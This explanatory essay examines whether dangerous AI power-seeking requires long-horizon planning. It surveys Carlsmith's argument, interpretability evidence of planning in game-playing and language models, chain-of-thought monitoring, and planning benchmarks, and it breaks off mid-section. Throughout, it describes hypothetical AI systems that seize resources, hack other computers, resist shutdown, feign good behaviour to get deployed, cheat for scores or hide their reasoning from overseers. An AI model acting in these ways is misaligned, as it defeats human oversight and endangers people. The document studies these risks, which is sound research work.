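# Agentic planning in AI systems and whether dangerous power-seeking needs long-horizon plans

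## What agentic planning is and how it came into the argument about power-seeking

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. The definition comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report is about the worry that advanced AI systems might seek power over people. They might gain or keep resources, access or influence useful for many different objectives, in ways that nobody intended and that people would find hard to reverse. Planning is central to this worry because a system that can predict the effects of its actions can presumably also work out that money or computing power would be useful, whatever its objective.

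On Carlsmith's account, power-seeking in practice depends on how an AI system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances combine. Planning is only one of those capabilities, so knowing that a system plans well is not enough to judge, before it is deployed, how dangerous it could be. How much planning should count is harder to say, and depends a good deal on what one means by planning.

### What counts as planning

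Carlsmith modelled agentic planning on a familiar kind of human thinking, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. The person uses a picture of cause and effect (if I cut on this side, the trunk falls towards the fence) to choose the action whose outcome best meets some set of criteria (nobody hurt, fence intact). Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is closer to a reflex, and Carlsmith grants that much of what people do may resemble this more than planning a trip. The boundary is blurry, and behaviour can be more or less like the planning examples.

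The definition does not require a particular internal mechanism. Programs that explicitly search through possible sequences of actions and score the results qualify. A system that works quite differently also qualifies if its inner workings are close enough to the two steps above that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it follows them.

People often read more into the word "agent" than Carlsmith meant by it, and he also listed what he was not assuming. An agentic planner's objectives can be short-term, complicated and different from one situation to the next. The system doesn't need an explicit objective function, meaning a formula inside it that scores outcomes. It may plan only some of the time, for instance after a user gives it a task, and it may act only by answering questions. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is planning.

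The planner also does not have to be a single system. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates the strategic work of its chief executive with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into sub-tasks and assigns them. Together the systems pursue the company's earnings, although none of them does so alone.

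Carlsmith applied this to the systems of the time and counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as an agentic planner, along with its successors and (as far as he understood them) various self-driving cars. He excluded thermostats, because a thermostat reliably brings about a certain temperature but does nothing close to planning with a model of the world. Neither does a forest fire or a ball rolling downhill. He was unsure about AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but this did not settle the question, because it was unclear to him whether AlphaStar represents the long-term consequences of its moves and acts in light of them.

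GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting model of 2020, was another open case. Something like planning might happen inside such a model as it generates text, even if the text doesn't show it. But Carlsmith was definite that writing a plan on request does not count as agentic planning. If someone gives the model the opening words of an excellent business plan, it may well produce the rest, but it is not planning in this sense unless it chooses those words to promote some objective of its own.

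### From planning to power

The idea that very different objectives call for the same intermediate steps predates Carlsmith's report. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces it to work by Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, who proposed "convergent instrumental goals" that are useful for a very wide range of final ends. These include survival, since an agent that no longer exists can achieve little, as well as keeping one's present goals intact, acquiring resources, and becoming better at thinking. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom made much explicit use of the concept of power, but later writers, including Carlsmith, grouped most of these goals under it.

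Carlsmith's version of the argument concerns systems with two properties besides agentic planning. The first is advanced capability, which means the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world when done at a high level, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. Carlsmith deliberately set this bar lower than human-level ability at all tasks, so some systems that meet it may pose little threat.

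The other property is strategic awareness. A planner has it when the models it uses in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could answer questions like what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could. AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. A language model may have much of the relevant knowledge, since its training text covers money, politics and computer security. Carlsmith noted that training a system on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation. But this knowledge counts as strategic awareness only if the system uses it in making plans.

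With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system uses a model of the world to choose actions that promote its objectives.
2. In some situation, those objectives lead it to do things that its designers did not intend.
3. In that situation more power would help with the objectives, as it would help with nearly any others.
4. The system's model of the world is good enough to represent this.
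5. By default, then, its planning will favour actions that gain or keep power, including in ways that its designers did not intend.

Carlsmith uses the example of an electrical grid to distinguish power-seeking from other harmful failures. An AI system manages the supply to two towns, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This harm comes from the system's objectives, but it is not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. Unlike the first failure, which stays within the power that people gave the system, a power-seeking failure can grow, and the system works against those trying to correct it.

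In Tarsney's version of the argument, getting from step 5 to a catastrophe requires two more premises. The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before deployment, that they have trained the tendency out, because great intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal and giving a system the right goals may be difficult. The second is that a system with superhuman abilities that pursues power would endanger humanity. Someone can accept steps 1 to 5 and still reject either premise. This helps explain why Carlsmith, who multiplied his probabilities for a longer list of premises, put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at only about 5% (he later raised this to more than 10%).

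Carlsmith calls step 5 an empirical claim and describes a way it could fail. Developers will presumably train hard against any power-seeking they can see, and they might end up with a grid system that plans cleverly on behalf of town A but never considers plans that involve grabbing anything. He doesn't claim to know, but he doubts that this would be easy, because the system's planning would always have to pass over options that are useful according to its own model.

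People seem to be an obvious counterexample, because they plan and understand what power is for, yet most of them do not devote their lives to getting it. Carlsmith answers that this has a lot to do with how much effort it takes. Founding a billion-dollar company is not worth the effort for most people, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He accepts that ethical limits also hold people back. If he is right about effort, the same planner could behave well where power is hard to get and badly where it is easy to get, so an assessor should be slow to assume that a clean record in one setting will carry over to the other.

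Philosophers have also questioned step 3. Tarsney reports that Gallow, in 2024, accepted some convergent instrumental goals but did not find power among them, and that Thorstad, in the same year, argued that the existing mathematical results on power-seeking do not establish what the researchers behind them hoped. Tarsney himself finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he also proves that in many situations one cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing something about its final goals. In those situations the argument yields no prediction. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, a case that worries people most but is also the furthest from anything observed.

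Carlsmith raised another weak point in his own argument, and it may be the most useful one for anyone assessing a real system. The argument needs the system to plan in a fairly strong sense, strong enough that if power would help and the system is in a position to see that, we should expect it to act accordingly. An assessor can easily show that a system plans in a looser sense, such as behaving sensibly over many steps, and then draw conclusions that hold only for the stronger one.

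Power-seeking may also depend less strictly on planning than the five steps suggest. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on advanced AI, agrees that an ability to plan should let a system recognise the value of power. But it adds that a system running on learned rules of thumb might also pursue power excessively, if those rules served it well enough.

### How a language model becomes an agent

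GPT-3 took in text and returned a continuation, and today's language models still basically work this way. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes the model as stateless, meaning that it samples a fresh answer on every call and retains nothing from earlier calls unless the caller includes it in the input. The software around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent.

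Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that crashes. The harness sends the model this request along with a list of tools, such as opening a file or running a command. The model writes out some working (its chain of thought), followed by a request to run the program. The harness runs it, adds the error message to the record and calls the model again, which then produces a request to open the file where the error arose. This repeats until the model produces a message that it has finished or the harness stops it. Each call only produces text, but together the calls form a plan, act on it, and revise it when the results come in.

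*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) argues that a harness has four necessary parts, and describes what happens when each is removed. Without the loop, the model answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot observe or change anything outside its own text. Without some management of its context (the limited amount of text it can take in at once), old output crowds out the useful information in a task of many steps. The fourth part is control, meaning limits and checks that do not depend on the model following instructions. De Macedo says that a system without control still acts, but nobody can tell whether it did what it reports. He does not count such a system as a harness, but it deserves more attention from an assessor because it has every means of acting and fewer limits on what it does.

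The tools also determine how much the system can do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the range of actions open to an AI system its "affordances", and compares a system with very few of them to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. A model with no tools is close to that position, and giving it a bank account and permission to run code lets it act on the world without changing its intelligence.

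Developers also train models for this sort of work, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. An episode is one attempt, from its first step to its score. The changes to the model persist after training, but the agent does not remember its episodes in any ordinary sense. *MemHarness* (2026) points out that standard training frameworks lack an explicit mechanism for accumulating and reusing experience across episodes. For an agent to draw on particular past experiences, developers have to add a memory, which stores records outside the model and puts the relevant ones back into its context.

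Carlsmith's example of a written plan, a business plan completed by GPT-3, was only a document because nothing acted on it. In what Tarsney calls a language agent, a user states an objective in plain language, the model develops a plan, and the surrounding system, or harness, carries out the plan and updates it on feedback. The written plan then guides action. Since Carlsmith allows a planner to consist of parts that do not plan on their own, the model and its harness should be assessed together. If a company ships a model with tools, a memory and several hours to work, tests of the model alone do not cover the product.

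### Three horizons

When people say that an AI system looks far ahead, they may mean any of three quantities. The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead that the system evaluates before it acts. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes planning as using an internal model to simulate future courses of events over a finite horizon, without carrying them out. The task horizon is the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The goal horizon is how far into the future the system is trying to affect outcomes.

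A gardener plants an oak so that her grandchildren will have shade in forty years. She plans about two steps ahead as she works, first digging the hole and then setting the tree in it. She succeeds about half the time at jobs that would take a skilled gardener a day, and usually fails at longer ones. Her planning horizon is two steps, her task horizon (at a 50% success rate) is one day, and her goal horizon is forty years. One of these can change without the others changing. With practice, she might learn to do week-long jobs while still planning two steps ahead. Or she might plant the tree just as well but only for the day's pay, which would shorten her goal horizon to an afternoon.

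Task horizon is the easiest of the three to misread. The research organisation METR, which publishes widely quoted estimates of it, describes it in a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long an agent can act on its own. When AI systems succeed, they are usually much faster than people. OpenAI uses similar categories for its internal work. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company estimates that, without human intervention, its agents now complete 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These percentages measure how large a job the agents can finish, not how far ahead they plan or whether they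 have goals beyond the job. An agent might finish a long job by taking one obvious step after another, with very little simulation of the future.

The goal horizon is a separate matter, but much of the argument about power depends on it. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning sets no minimum horizon, so a system whose objective ends when the user closes the window can fully satisfy it. But the systems that worry him most plan for long-term objectives. Such objectives leave time to acquire power and then use it, and they can give a system reason to accept short-term disadvantages, such as behaving well in order to get deployed. A myopic system, one with a short goal horizon, has weaker reasons to do these things. Carlsmith adds that an extremely capable system might still do a lot of harm in a short span.

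Rohin Shah, who leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, is optimistic partly because of the same distinction. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that developers will not run reinforcement learning over year-long episodes, and that he expects a week or a month at most. If such training goes wrong, his default prediction is a system that cheats to get a high score at the end of the week. Taking over the world would need a goal with a much longer horizon. Shah thinks it plausible enough to work on that deceptive habits from short tasks could carry over to long ones, but he sees no good argument for expecting it by default.

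## Deciding whether a system plans

The concepts of a planning horizon and a goal horizon only apply to a system that plans, so an assessor first has to determine whether the system does. The evidence can come from the system's behaviour, the reasoning it writes down while working, or the computation inside its neural network.

Behaviour, written reasoning and internal computation provide different kinds of evidence that a system plans. If a system changes course sensibly whenever its goal or its obstacles change, we can predict what it does by treating it as a planner, and Carlsmith's definition requires little more than that. But behaviour doesn't show how the system does this, so it's unclear how far the pattern will hold in untested situations. Written reasoning can show which options went into a choice, although a system may plan without writing anything down or write a plan it doesn't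 use. Experiments on the internal computation can show that a plan exists and that the output depends on it. This is the strongest evidence available, but the experiments described below cover only games, small puzzles and short pieces of text.

### Changing the goal or the obstacles

Suppose a hospital robot takes the same corridor to the pharmacy every morning. It might be planning the route or repeating a memorised one, and watching more of the same trips would not show which. Someone could test this by blocking the corridor or asking for the delivery to go to the laboratory. A robot that plans can use its map to find a new route, while one with a memorised route will stop at the barrier or go to the pharmacy anyway. The robot should not have met these changes in training, because it may then have memorised the detours too.

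Researchers often study planning with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small walled grid. A careless early push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so quick reactions are not enough. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a neural network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). The network was "model-free", meaning it was given no explicit model of the game for trying out moves in advance. It still did very well, and it solved considerably more puzzles when it had extra time at the start, before committing to a strategy. The board doesn't change during that time, so the improvement must come from further computation about the same position.

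A follow-up, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7% and helped more on levels with longer solutions. Without them, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The paper suggests, with moderate confidence, that the network needs the extra time to develop its plan far enough to avoid a push that makes the level unsolvable.

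This looks much like planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour in the levels researchers tested. The difference hardly matters for predicting how the network plays those levels, but it matters more for predicting what a system will do in settings unlike its tests, which is one reason to examine its internals.

### Finding a plan inside a network

A neural network turns its input into an output through successive layers of numbers called activations. To find out what these numbers represent, researchers train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict some fact from them, such as where a box will end up. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations while the network runs, then check whether its behaviour changes to match.

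In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did both with a Sokoban network of the kind Guez and colleagues had introduced. For an agent to count as planning, they required it to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence.

For the first condition, they trained probes to predict, for every square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than control probes that received only the picture of the board. Together, the predictions for individual squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

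The evidence on evaluation comes more from examples. In some levels, the probes showed the network starting with an obvious route, dropping it when it turned out to be blocked, and building a longer one. The routes also adapted in levels where walls appeared and disappeared. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

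To test the last condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. The agent normally takes the short one. They altered its activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. They ran the test at each of the network's three layers, using 200 levels for the agent's own path and another 200 for the path of a box.

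| What the intervention changed | Success using the learned representations | Success using random ones |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90% to 99%, depending on the layer | 28% to 34% |
| The path of a box | 56% to 81%, depending on the layer | 4% to 32% |

The results for boxes are weaker, but in both cases the researchers could rewrite the plan and usually get the matching behaviour.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a Sokoban network plans. The network stores future pushes in particular groups of activations, and the connections between these groups encode how each action changes a position. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal. Where a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that an alternative can take over.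 The network learned part of a model of the game and a way of searching with it, although nobody had built in either, so the lack of a built-in planner doesn't show that a system doesn't plan.

Bush and colleagues caution that it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is a small, fully visible environment with fixed rules, and it suits a network whose activations are laid out like the board.

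### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

Chess is a harder case. Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of it does not, to exclude positions where simple pattern recognition is enough.

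For each puzzle, the researchers made a second board with a small alteration, such as one piece added or removed, that changed Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then used a method called activation patching, running Leela on the original board while copying in the activations for one square from the altered board. If this makes Leela's answer worse, the original activations on that square held information that the network needed.

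The square where Leela's piece would land on its second move, after the opponent's reply, stood out. In one of the network's middle layers, patching that square reduced the odds of the correct first move by about as much, on average, as a fall in its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination, the most important remaining square had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds. A probe also predicted the later move with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and their method follows only the single best line of play.

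*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position, so a single figure for a system's planning horizon can hide a lot of variation, even within one game.

A network can find the best move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of chess puzzles where Leela does this. They read off the move that the network would have chosen at each layer. In these puzzles, the correct move ranked first in the middle layers but was overtaken in the final layers, usually by a quieter move. The look-ahead was working normally. In 97% of these cases, the part of the network that estimates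 winning chances rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

The researchers suspected a learned preference for cautious play, such as protecting the king, which is sensible in most games but wrong in positions that call for a sacrifice. When they adjusted the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. (They call these preferences "safety priors", but the safety in question is the king's.)

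Evidence that a system looks ahead does not establish that it will act on what it finds. An assessor also cannot infer from harmless behaviour that the system found no harmful option, because a habit acquired in training may be suppressing that option. If so, anything that weakens the habit, including further training for another purpose, could change the behaviour without making the system better at planning. Chess experiments cannot show how often this happens in language models, but the possibility is a reason to ask why a system behaved well, as well as whether it did.

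### What language models plan without writing it down

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. Researchers use the term "latent planning" for planning that happens inside these passes and does not appear in the text.

The best-known example comes from Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the model's activations already represented "rabbit" as a candidate. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model more often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They could also inject an unrelated word such as "green" and make the line end with it. *What's the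 plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that this evidence rests on a few persuasive examples from a single closed model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce it.

Maar and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method on 23 open models from four families. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added this difference at a single token near the end of the first line. In one case, this changed the ending of the second line from "sing" to "bathed in a golden light". The method changed rhymes across models, including some with only a billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers), and the researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal.

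Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard and got a more negative result. They argue that reading a future word from the activations doesn't prove planning. The future output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable, but counting in twos requires no plan. They require the internal representation both to cause the later word (forward planning) and to shape the words in between so that the later word fits (backward planning).

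One simple test of planning uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The smallest models in the Qwen-3 family always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Removing its internal representations of "accountant" and similar planned words made it worse at choosing "an", and boosting such representations in cases where models had failed improved their performance. These results show that the larger model plans one word ahead.

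The results for couplets were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models towards a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%. But the models were about as likely to reach the new rhyme from the line they had originally written as from the line written under the intervention, so the earlier words were not setting up the rhyme. The researchers conclude that the models settle on a rhyme early but mostly do not write towards it, although they found a few cases of local preparation for short phrases such as "in the night".

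Part of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, which shows some preparation. Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test, requiring the altered line to lead to the new rhyme better than the original line did. Both results are consistent with these models, none with more than 32 billion parameters, committing early to a word or a sound and doing only a little to prepare for it.

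Choosing a rhyme is only one decision, though. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how many steps a model can work through in a single pass. Their puzzle resembles a railway hub with several lines of equal length. Given a list of neighbouring stations and the name of one terminus, the model must name the first station on the line to that terminus. All the lines look alike near the hub, so the model has to trace the connections between the hub and the terminus. The researchers trained each model on lines of a single length and rewarded it only for the final answer.

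A small network trained from scratch solved lines of three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, both far larger, solved lines of five. The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, but it solved lines of seven with worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because a model passed a given length if it did detectably better than guessing. Models taught to write out the steps solved lines of twenty, the longest tried, after only 20 training updates.

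The ceiling comes partly from the difficulty of learning longer lines. Models trained on five-step lines solved some eight-step ones, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks learned to handle at least 15 steps in one pass because their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones. Different training could therefore raise the ceiling. The researchers also tested only this one kind of puzzle.

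The experiment suggests that a language model can plan only a short way ahead without writing the plan down, so its text is worth reading for signs of longer plans. This doesn't limit how far an agent can plan overall, since an agent chains together thousands of passes and can take notes as it goes.

### Why written reasoning is useful but incomplete

A chain of thought often contains what an assessor would look for in a plan. It may list options, predict what each would lead to, and reject some. An overseer can read it before the system acts, without special access to the network's activations. According to Hanna and Ameisen, researchers have induced models to scheme, meaning to work towards secret goals, and caught them by reading their chains of thought. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that a chain of thought tends to be faithful to the model's actual reasoning when the task is too hard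 to do without it.

That condition matters because, on an easy task, a model may write out its reasoning after it has in effect made its choice. Maar and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models frequently wrote out reasoning that justified it. The conclusion came first and shaped the reasoning, but an assessor who read only the text would think the reasoning had led to the conclusion.

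Xu and colleagues draw a related distinction between a model that must write out its reasoning to succeed and one that merely tends to. Training could weaken this tendency by rewarding a model for hiding its reasoning or cutting it short.

A written plan is therefore good evidence of planning when the task is hard, the reasoning came before the action, and the action followed the reasoning. An assessor can test whether the agent is following its plan by editing the plan partway through. If the agent's next steps follow the edited version, the plan was guiding them. If the steps don't change, the plan probably wasn't guiding them, though the agent may have noticed the edit and gone back to its original idea. The absence of a written plan is much weaker evidence that a system doesn't plan. Leela and the Sokoban networks write nothing, and a language model may not write down a plan for an act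 that needs only two or three steps of foresight.

### The objection that models only imitate plans

Language models learn from human writing, including project plans, recipes, military histories and chess commentary. A sceptic can say that when a model seems to plan, it is reproducing the form of such texts. In one version of this argument, which Maar and colleagues quote from Kambhampati and colleagues, a system that takes constant time to produce each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own.

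That argument is somewhat convincing for a single pass, and the results of Xu and colleagues fit it quite well. It is less convincing for an agent, which can generate as many tokens as it needs and checks its ideas against what its tools return. The broader claim about imitation is harder to refute by experiment, because a good enough imitation of planning will pass the same tests as real planning. Guez and colleagues ask what one should say about a network that has learned from examples to emulate a planning process almost perfectly.

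Carlsmith avoids having to decide whether a system really plans. People dispute whether even humans "actually" plan in his sense, and he requires only that AI systems, like humans, do something "close enough to justify predicting their behavior" as planning. He adds that all complex thinking consists of many simpler steps, so finding rules of thumb inside a system doesn't settle whether the whole process resembles planning a trip. If an agent imitates a competent planner well enough to get around new obstacles and reach its goal, the argument about power applies to it as much as to a "real" planner.

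This seems right to me, but we can trust a standard based on prediction only in the range of situations where someone has checked the predictions.

 

An imitator and a planner could behave differently in the situations that matter most here, where a system has a chance to gain power. An agent that has learned how people fix software may copy them faithfully, including their habit of not breaking into the company's other computers, even where a planner with the same objective would see an advantage in doing so. Assuming that an imitator plans could also lead an assessor to miss power-seeking, because human writing contains plenty of stories about machines that seize power, and an imitator might follow one even where its task gave it no reason to. Under the standard, an assessor should treat a system as a planner where that assumption has predicted its behaviour well. Few tests offer a chance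 at real power, so the standard doesn't settle whether to treat a system as a planner when it has one.

### Three systems classified

If a chatbot writes a business plan at a user's request, the document, like a plan that GPT-3 might complete, is not evidence that the system is planning for the business. But if the chatbot drafts the plan, checks it against the user's budget and revises it, it may well be planning its answer, with an objective that ends with the reply.

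To test whether a system has an objective beyond its answers, an assessor could vary the facts so that the user's interests and a suspected aim, such as selling the developer's services, call for different advice. If the advice always follows the user's interests, the assessor can reasonably classify the system as one that may plan its answers, with no evidence that it plans for anything else.

The coding agent that repairs a crashing program is an easier case. An assessor can move the faulty file, take away a tool, or add a requirement halfway through that the program keep its old behaviour. If the agent finds another way to meet the request each time and drops steps that no longer serve it, it is an agentic planner for that job. The record of its reasoning and tool calls should show these changes, and the assessor can reach this verdict without examining the network's internals. These tests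 do not show whether the agent uses what it knows about computing power or about being switched off in its planning.

An assessor who tests only the parts of a system can miss planning done by the whole. In Carlsmith's example of an automated company, several systems share the chief executive's strategic work, and probes on any one of them might find no plan to raise earnings. The assessor can test the whole company by replacing the system that predicts earnings with one that predicts market share and leaving the rest alone. If the company's actions shift towards market share, and it finds new ways to proceed when a supplier drops out, then the company is an agentic planner even though none of its parts is. The same reasoning applies to a group of agents that divide up a task. Testing the parts one by one would also miss the effect of removing the system that predicts whether people would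 find a plan legal and ethical. The company would still plan for earnings just as well, but with one fewer limit on how it pursued them.

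## Measuring how well a system plans and how long it keeps going

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying out those steps. The coding agent that repairs a crashing program might fail at planning by choosing a poor order of steps, or at execution by losing its place halfway through a good plan.

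An assessor needs to know both how well a system plans and how reliably it carries out plans. A system that writes good plans but loses track of them is dangerous mainly when a person or another system carries them out. Even a poor planner can do a lot with a plan that someone else supplies, if it executes reliably.

### Writing a valid plan

Researchers who study automated planning use puzzles with exact rules, so that a program can check any proposed plan. In Blocksworld, probably the best known of these puzzles, a hand moves coloured blocks between stacks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it.

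*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, gives an example in which a yellow block sits on an orange one and a red block sits on a blue one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four steps: lift the yellow block off the orange one, put it on the table, pick up the orange block and place it on the red one. GPT-4's plan had six steps because it unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one. The plan still worked, so it counted as correct.

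GPT-4 found a valid plan for only 34% of 600 small Blocksworld problems, and InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, did so for 7%. When told of an unexpected change, such as the block in the hand turning up on another stack, GPT-4 replanned successfully 48% of the time.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers). o1-preview solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems, while the best ordinary language model solved 62.6%. But its score fell to 52.8% when the researchers disguised the puzzle by replacing its words with unrelated ones, and to 37.3% when they used random strings. On larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original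 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

The researchers also gave o1-preview goals that no plan could reach. It recognised 27% of them as impossible and wrote a full, useless plan for 54%. A system that can't tell when a plan will fail is less likely to succeed at anything ambitious, which lowers risk, but it may also attempt things that a better planner would leave alone, which raises it.

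These results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with conventional planners on 360 newly generated problems across eight puzzles, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received the formal rules and had no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes for each problem, and one of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won its track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers later extended the comparison to models from 2026.

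| System | Problems solved, out of 360 | Solved with names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Memory of similar puzzles may explain part of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle, such as Sokoban, behind the random strings. But it never recognised four of the puzzles, and across those four it solved only seven fewer problems when they were disguised. These results make it hard to maintain that language models cannot write valid plans.

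It is less clear how far ahead the models look, because a long plan can require little foresight. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift-scheduling puzzle, but this does not show that it looked 1,729 steps ahead. Gemini often solved Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and rebuilding the stacks, which takes many steps but very little foresight. Corrêa and colleagues found that the models did particularly well in puzzles with repetitive action patterns. In Sokoban, which demands more foresight, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems, while the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Conventional planners also use far less computing power and remain much better at finding the shortest plan.

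Puzzles like these come with a complete list of rules and actions, but in real work an agent often has to choose from a large set of tools, many of them irrelevant. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests planning with large toolsets, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77% of the tasks right and GPT-5.4 got 52%, while two small open models got none right. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) compares writing out a whole plan with choosing one step at a time. Adding irrelevant tools lowered GPT-5's score for whole plans from 77% to 55%, but its score for single steps fell only from 85% to 79%. Most agents can choose their steps as they go, so a test that requires the whole plan in advance may understate what they can do.

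### When the best next step is a trap

An agent that chooses one step at a time can get stuck, because the move that scores best now may lead to a dead end. Suppose an agent has to get a parcel from a depot to an island 60 kilometres away, and it scores each move by how much closer the parcel gets. It can drive to a west harbour, 20 kilometres from the island, or an east harbour, 50 kilometres from the island. The west harbour scores better, so the agent drives there, but no ferry leaves from it today. The agent had the timetable but didn't use it to score the first move. If it had looked one step past each harbour, it would have gone east despite the lower score.

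Keeping more than one partial route helps only up to a point. An agent that uses beam search to keep its two best partial routes would still have the east harbour on its list. But if there were a second dead end 30 kilometres from the island, the two dead ends would fill the list and the east harbour would drop off.

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that language models doing ordinary step-by-step reasoning behave like the agent that drives west. They tested this with questions that require following links through a database of facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The part of the database that the agent searched always contained a valid path to the answer. The researchers kept the model (Llama 3.1 8B by default) and the scores the same, and changed only how the agent chose its next link.

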